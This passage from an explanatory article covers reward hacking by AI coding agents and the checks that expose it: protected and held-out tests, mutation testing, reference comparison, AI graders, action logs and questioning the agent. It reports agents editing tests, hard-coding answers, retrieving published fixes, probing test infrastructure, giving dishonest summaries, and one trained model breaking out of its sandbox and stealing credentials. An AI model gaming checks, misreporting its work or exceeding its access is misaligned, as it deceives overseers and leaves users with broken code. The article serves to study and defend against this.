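The other limit is time. Cursor says that Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose a user reports that a program gives the wrong number of days for February 2024, and the agent responds by changing the test. A user who checks the program again will see that the answer is still wrong and complain. If the agent instead adds a special case for 2024, the user will see the right answer and keep the edit. The fault will reappear in February 2028, long after the model was rewarded. Training on these two reactions would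 teach the model to add special cases instead of editing tests, so it would game the reward in a way users are less likely to notice. Wen and colleagues saw something similar. After a model was trained on two simple tests, students approved its wrong programs more often.

Even a user who discovers the fault later may not produce a useful signal, because they may repair it themselves or not know which edit caused it. If they ask the agent to fix it and keep the result, the agent could earn a second reward for repairing its own gamed fix. A company could avoid this by tracing later bug fixes back to the original edits and lowering the rewards for those edits, but that would take months, and Cursor replaces its model every few hours. Tracing would also miss faults that nobody notices.

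Public complaints show that users catch some gaming. The collection in Reward Hacking in the Wild includes cases that cost thousands of dollars. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks, for which feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should expose faults that appear only when the parts are combined, but users will also have more code to check and will give a single judgment on all of it.

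Customers can reinforce gaming through their choice of agent, without any training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats this as the same kind of selection as in training, since a customer gives the next job to the agent that completed the last one. An agent that games therefore gets the next job if the customer wrongly believes it completed the last one. Hu and colleagues tested a version of this by having AI systems, in place of customers, assign a task to one of four coding agents after seeing the agents' earlier submissions and their pass records from the leaky grader. Several chose the agent trained to game the grader more often than they chose an untrained version of the same model, even though they were supposed to get the tasks solved correctly at low cost and could read the code. Human customers may know their own software better, but they often have less time to check the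 code.

### Effects beyond the tests

Training on gamed rewards may also change how a model behaves in other situations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that training on coding tasks could lead a model to hack rewards using what it already knew about its testing environment. Hu and colleagues report that the researchers also observed misaligned reasoning behind final answers that looked safe. In August 2026, Anthropic's Qi, Wright and colleagues reported in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that they had trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments they knew it could game. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, which the version from before this training never did. The trained model seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader. *Measuring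 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how far a model follows what it believes its grader rewards when its developer or user wants the opposite. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents with reversed claims about who preferred which coding style, then compared how often each copy used a given style. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3. In another model, it was 86 points after reward-hacking training, compared with 33 without it. These effects don't always appear. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to game their training tasks but carried this over only to a limited extent, mostly to similar tasks. Qi, Wright and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible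 risk factor behind recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems. When Anthropic later investigated four such incidents involving its own models, however, it could not identify a single root cause in training for the biased reasoning it had found.

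## Which checks can expose a gamed fix?

A check can expose a gamed fix if it uses something the agent couldn't arrange in advance, such as an input the agent never saw or a record of its actions. The table applies several checks to the three faulty leap-year patches. A patch with the full leap-year rule would pass every check.

| Check | Every fourth year (incomplete) | Special case for 2024 (gamed) | Edited test (gamed) |
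|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original test from a protected copy | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Held-out test for 2028 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Held-out test for 2100 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Held-out tests for 2028 and 2100 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Run the agent's version of the test on the old code, where it should fail | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Compare with a correct function for every year | Caught | Caught | Caught |
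| Human review | Missed if the reviewer believes the same rule | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| AI grader told to reject special cases and weakened tests | Caught only if it also checks the rule | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| Read the record of the agent's actions | Missed | Probably caught | Probably caught |
| Ask the agent | Missed | Depends on its honesty | Depends on its honesty |

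No single extra test catches all three patches.

### Tests the agent can't edit or see

A grader can protect the tests by applying only the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and running the original tests there. *DeepSWE v1.1*, an update to the DeepSWE benchmark, describes running these steps in a fresh container, separate from the one where the agent works. The agent's container also lacks the later project history, which could contain the fix.

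This check takes little more than a second test run, but it misses the special case for 2024, because that patch didn't change the test. It also misses tricks that run as part of the program, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything. If a company rewarded agents for passing protected tests, they would gain nothing by editing the tests but could still gain by writing special cases. Protected tests can also reject correct work. If the user wants the function to return the text "29 days" instead of a number, someone other than the agent has to change the old test.

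Held-out tests catch fixes that handle only the inputs in the visible tests, as long as they cover other inputs. But somebody has to write them, and they reveal only the faults their author thought to look for. Compagna (2026, *Claude Fable 5*) tested Anthropic's model on 200 real tasks of fixing security vulnerabilities. It solved 59.8% of them as judged by functional tests, which check that the software works, but 19.0% as judged by security tests.

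Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If an agent sees the message "expected 29 for 2028", it can add 2028 to its list of special years. A company that always releases the version with the best held-out score is optimising for those tests too, though more slowly.

### Planting bugs to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes small faulty copies of a program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. As *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) defines it, a test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and

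mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants generated.

Suppose a tool plants four bugs in the correct February function.

| Planted bug | Test for 2024 | Tests for 2024 and 2028 | Tests for 2024, 2028 and 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 28 | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Returns 29 only for 2024 | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Treats every fourth year as a leap year | Survives | Survives | Killed |
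| Treats no century year as a leap year | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Mutation score | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The last mutant gives 28 days for February 2000, which had 29. A patch with that fault would pass both held-out tests in the first table. Only a test for a year divisible by 400, such as 2000, would expose it.

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) credits DeMillo and colleagues with introducing mutation testing and cites evidence that the mutation score is a useful proxy for how well tests detect real faults. It also found that tests can exercise most of a system and still have a low mutation score.

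Mutation testing is slow because the tests have to run once for every mutant. With 200 mutants and tests that take ten minutes, that is about 33 hours of computing. Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original. If a tool changes "years divisible by 100" to "years divisible by 50" in a leap-year function, the function still gives the right answer for every year, because the extra years the new rule excludes, such as 2050, are not divisible by 4 anyway.

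Coding agents are poor at writing tests that catch mutants, which are bugs introduced on purpose. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests from a program's specification. Most agents had validity scores between 88% and 96%, so their tests were usually sound, but their mutation scores were only 38% to 56%. Spending more helped, with diminishing returns. When an agent reports that its work passes its own large test suite, the tests might therefore have missed about half of the possible bugs.

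Mutation testing can give a gamed fix a higher score than a genuine one if the tool plants the bugs in the agent's own code. The special-case patch contains three numbers: 2024, 29 and 28. A tool that adds 1 to each number in turn produces three mutants, and one test for 2024 and one for 2023 kill all three. The genuine fix has extra rules for century years that neither test reaches, so some of its mutants survive. A company can avoid this by planting the bugs in a solution it knows to be correct.

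*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) rewards a model during training for writing tests that catch planted bugs. In its worked example, the model fixes a bug by changing eleven lines and writes a test. An adversary then makes eight subtly wrong variants of the fix, spread over five kinds of fault. A test that only confirms that the reported input no longer causes an error catches at most one variant and gets almost no reward. A test gets no credit for a crash, because it has to detect the wrong result. This reward discourages shallow tests, but it can't replace a separate check that the patch is correct, because the variants come from the model's own patch.

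### Recounting the scores

Several audits of SWE-bench rescored the agents with stronger tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), which introduced PatchDiff, also measured how far the average score fell. *UTBoost* covered both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks. Yu and colleagues planted wrong patches and also wrote tests for code that the existing ones didn't cover.

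| Study | Passing patches rejected | Effect on scores or rankings |
|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | 7.8% | Average score down 4.5 points |
| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Lite | 176 patches | 18 of 44 agents changed rank |
| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Verified | 169 patches | 11 of 45 agents changed rank |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% | Top score down from 78.8% to 62.2% |

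*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues that checked 251 patches from one older agent by hand and found that 32 (12.75%) were wrong but had passed the tests. Adding tests doesn't require reading every patch.

Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500 tasks, which they say is 25 times as many as in earlier work. The higher rejection rate therefore partly reflects more thorough testing, though the agents differed too. The stronger tests may also reject some correct patches, as the TestJack audit suggested.

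### Comparing a patch with a known answer

If a correct version of the program exists, a checker can run it and the patched version on the same inputs and compare the outputs. For the February function, it can try every year from 1 to 9999. The special-case patch is wrong for 2,423 of them, and the unchanged function behind the edited test is wrong for 2,424. The every-fourth-year patch is wrong for only 75.

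Most programs have too many inputs to test them all, so the checker has to sample. Comparing results on random inputs exposes crude gaming well but often misses honest mistakes that affect few inputs. Twenty random years would expose either gamed patch 99.6% of the time, but would expose the honest every-fourth-year patch only 14% of the time. A 95% chance of catching that patch would require about 400 random years.

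Customers rarely have a correct version, since they wouldn't need the agent if they did. The main exception is work that shouldn't change what a program does, such as making it faster, because the old version can serve as the reference. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes one such task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to write a replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Hidden checks compare the replacement's answers with those of NetworkX and require it to be at least 5,000 times faster.

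peralice gave this task to Claude Fable 5.2 with a higher speed target. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader was timing, and tailored its optimisations to the evaluation's examples. The answers can all match the reference while the speed is partly an illusion.

A reference can also be wrong. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark by the company Cognition, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. In one case, an AI agent auditing the tasks found a security vulnerability in the merged change. The PatchDiff audit also found that a difference from the reference isn't always an error.

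### Reviewers and written criteria

A person reading a patch can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, and METR's maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. But human review is expensive, and people can review only what reaches them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, lists a case in which the model tried to claim that a human had written its code to avoid a second review. A simple rule could require separate approval for any change to an existing test. That would alert a reviewer to the edited leap-year test even in a thousand-line patch, but it wouldn't flag the special case.

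An AI grader applies written criteria to every patch, at a much lower cost. FrontierCode combines such graders with most of the checks above. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and decided what they would require of a patch before merging it. Each task took over 40 hours.

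Hidden tests check whether the patch works, and the project's own tools check whether it builds and follows the style rules. Another check runs the agent's tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. This would catch the edited leap-year test, which would pass because it expects the old code's wrong answer. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and how many lines. An AI grader judges the code's design and readability.

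Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

One task asks for a new function that all warning messages should go through. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is currently the same as if the whole warning had gone through the function, so a test of the output would pass either way. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made sending the whole warning through the function a blocking criterion, so the patch failed.

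To avoid rejecting correct patches, FrontierCode also uses an AI tool to adapt the tests to the agent's choices, such as function names, when a task has several valid solutions. This makes the tests less likely to be too strict, but the tool could adjust a test too far to fit a patch.

Lu and colleagues also test the criteria before using them. Each task's writer tries to pass with a wrong solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and Devin looks for further loopholes. The writer then submits a correct solution that differs from the reference, to check that the criteria accept it. Cognition reports a rate of wrong passes 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, although elsewhere the same post applies the 81% to both wrong passes and wrong rejections. Outsiders can't easily check the figure, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them.

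According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 solved 95% of SWE-bench Verified, but its patches met all the blocking criteria on only 30.2% of FrontierCode's hardest 50 tasks. These tasks are harder, and a working patch can fail because of its design or scope, so the gap of about 65 points doesn't measure how often the model gamed a fix.

Version 2.0, released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria. Many test thoroughness, for example whether an agent that fixes a bug also fixes it in a similar place nearby. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score, 45.5%.

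Cognition also uses FrontierCode to advertise its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. SWE-2 scored only 23.9% on version 2.0, but Kimi K3, the open model that Cognition built it from, fell by almost the same amount, from 44.2% to 17.7%. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether Cognition tuned SWE-2 to its own benchmark.

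Training a model on an AI grader's verdicts rewards whatever convinces the grader. Brown and colleagues showed with their false notes that AI judges can be swayed, and people can be too. When peralice's grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them and first thought the grader was faulty, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. But the numbers in that account differed slightly from those in the code. Graders and reviewers should therefore judge the code before they read the agent's description of it.

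### What the agent did and what it admits

The record of an agent's actions can reveal gaming that leaves no trace in the patch, such as looking up the published fix or editing a test and then restoring it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the Cursor audit that Gui cites, in which an AI agent read such records. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor sells a competing model, but scores dropped after it sealed the environment, which supports the audit's finding.

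Sealing the environment prevents agents from retrieving existing fixes but doesn't stop them from trying. Gui's agents kept searching for fixes that weren't there, and Gui thinks they learned to do this in training environments that leaked the answers.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI used an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI checked the monitor against cases that people had identified, and calls its counts lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

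Reviewers can't rely on a model's written reasoning alone to catch cheating, because models often didn't mention it there. Opus 4.7 chooses how much reasoning to write and rarely wrote any for the cheating action. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and did it anyway. A list of forbidden actions is not enough either. When Kouremetis told models not to search for solutions and threatened penalties, the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure.

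The easiest check is to ask the agent. AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Many said the action was allowed, which may sometimes have been a real misunderstanding.

Asking an agent whether it gamed a patch can expose some gamed fixes, but a denial is weak evidence that a patch is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 patches are gamed, and the agent admits to half of those and never confesses falsely. Of the 90 patches it denies gaming, 10 are gamed, so a denial only lowers the chance of gaming from 20% to 11%. Questioning would not expose the patch that treats every fourth year as a leap year, because an agent that believes this rule has nothing to admit.

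Some models are becoming more truthful about their code, which makes their summaries more useful as a check. Digital Applied (2026), in a review of Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases in one evaluation, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the card also lists a case in which the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. If training rewarded models for admitting problems or for reporting none, a model could learn to give whichever answer scored better.

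### Who can run the checks

A customer can run several of these checks without the vendor's help. They can keep a copy of the tests where the agent can't change it, hold back a few tests for each important feature, and have a different model review the patch against written criteria. They can often get records of their own sessions too. They usually lack a reference solution and time. Cognition can reuse 40 hours of work on a task for every model it tests, but a customer needs each task done only once.

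Outside evaluators can compare models on the same tasks, and many have no product to sell. AISI reviews records by hand for all the capability results it publishes. Terminal-Bench requires the records of every passing run submitted to its leaderboard and gives a run zero if the agent found the solution online. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a test by the data company Scale AI in which blocking access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, lowered models' performance by about 15%.

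An outside page can also just repeat a vendor's figures. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard. It notes that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that Cognition flagged for unfair internet use, which removes at least one kind of gaming from the scores.

Vendors have the most evidence because they hold the training environments and their own test records. Anthropic publishes some of its findings. Its system card for Fable 5 covers the honesty of code summaries and how often the model reasons about being graded, and the card for an earlier model has a section on reward hacking evaluations. But the summary table in the Fable 5 card lists pass rates for SWE-bench Verified and Pro without the share of passes that were gamed. Customers see even less, because their dashboards count acceptances and merges but not how many merged patches changed an existing test.
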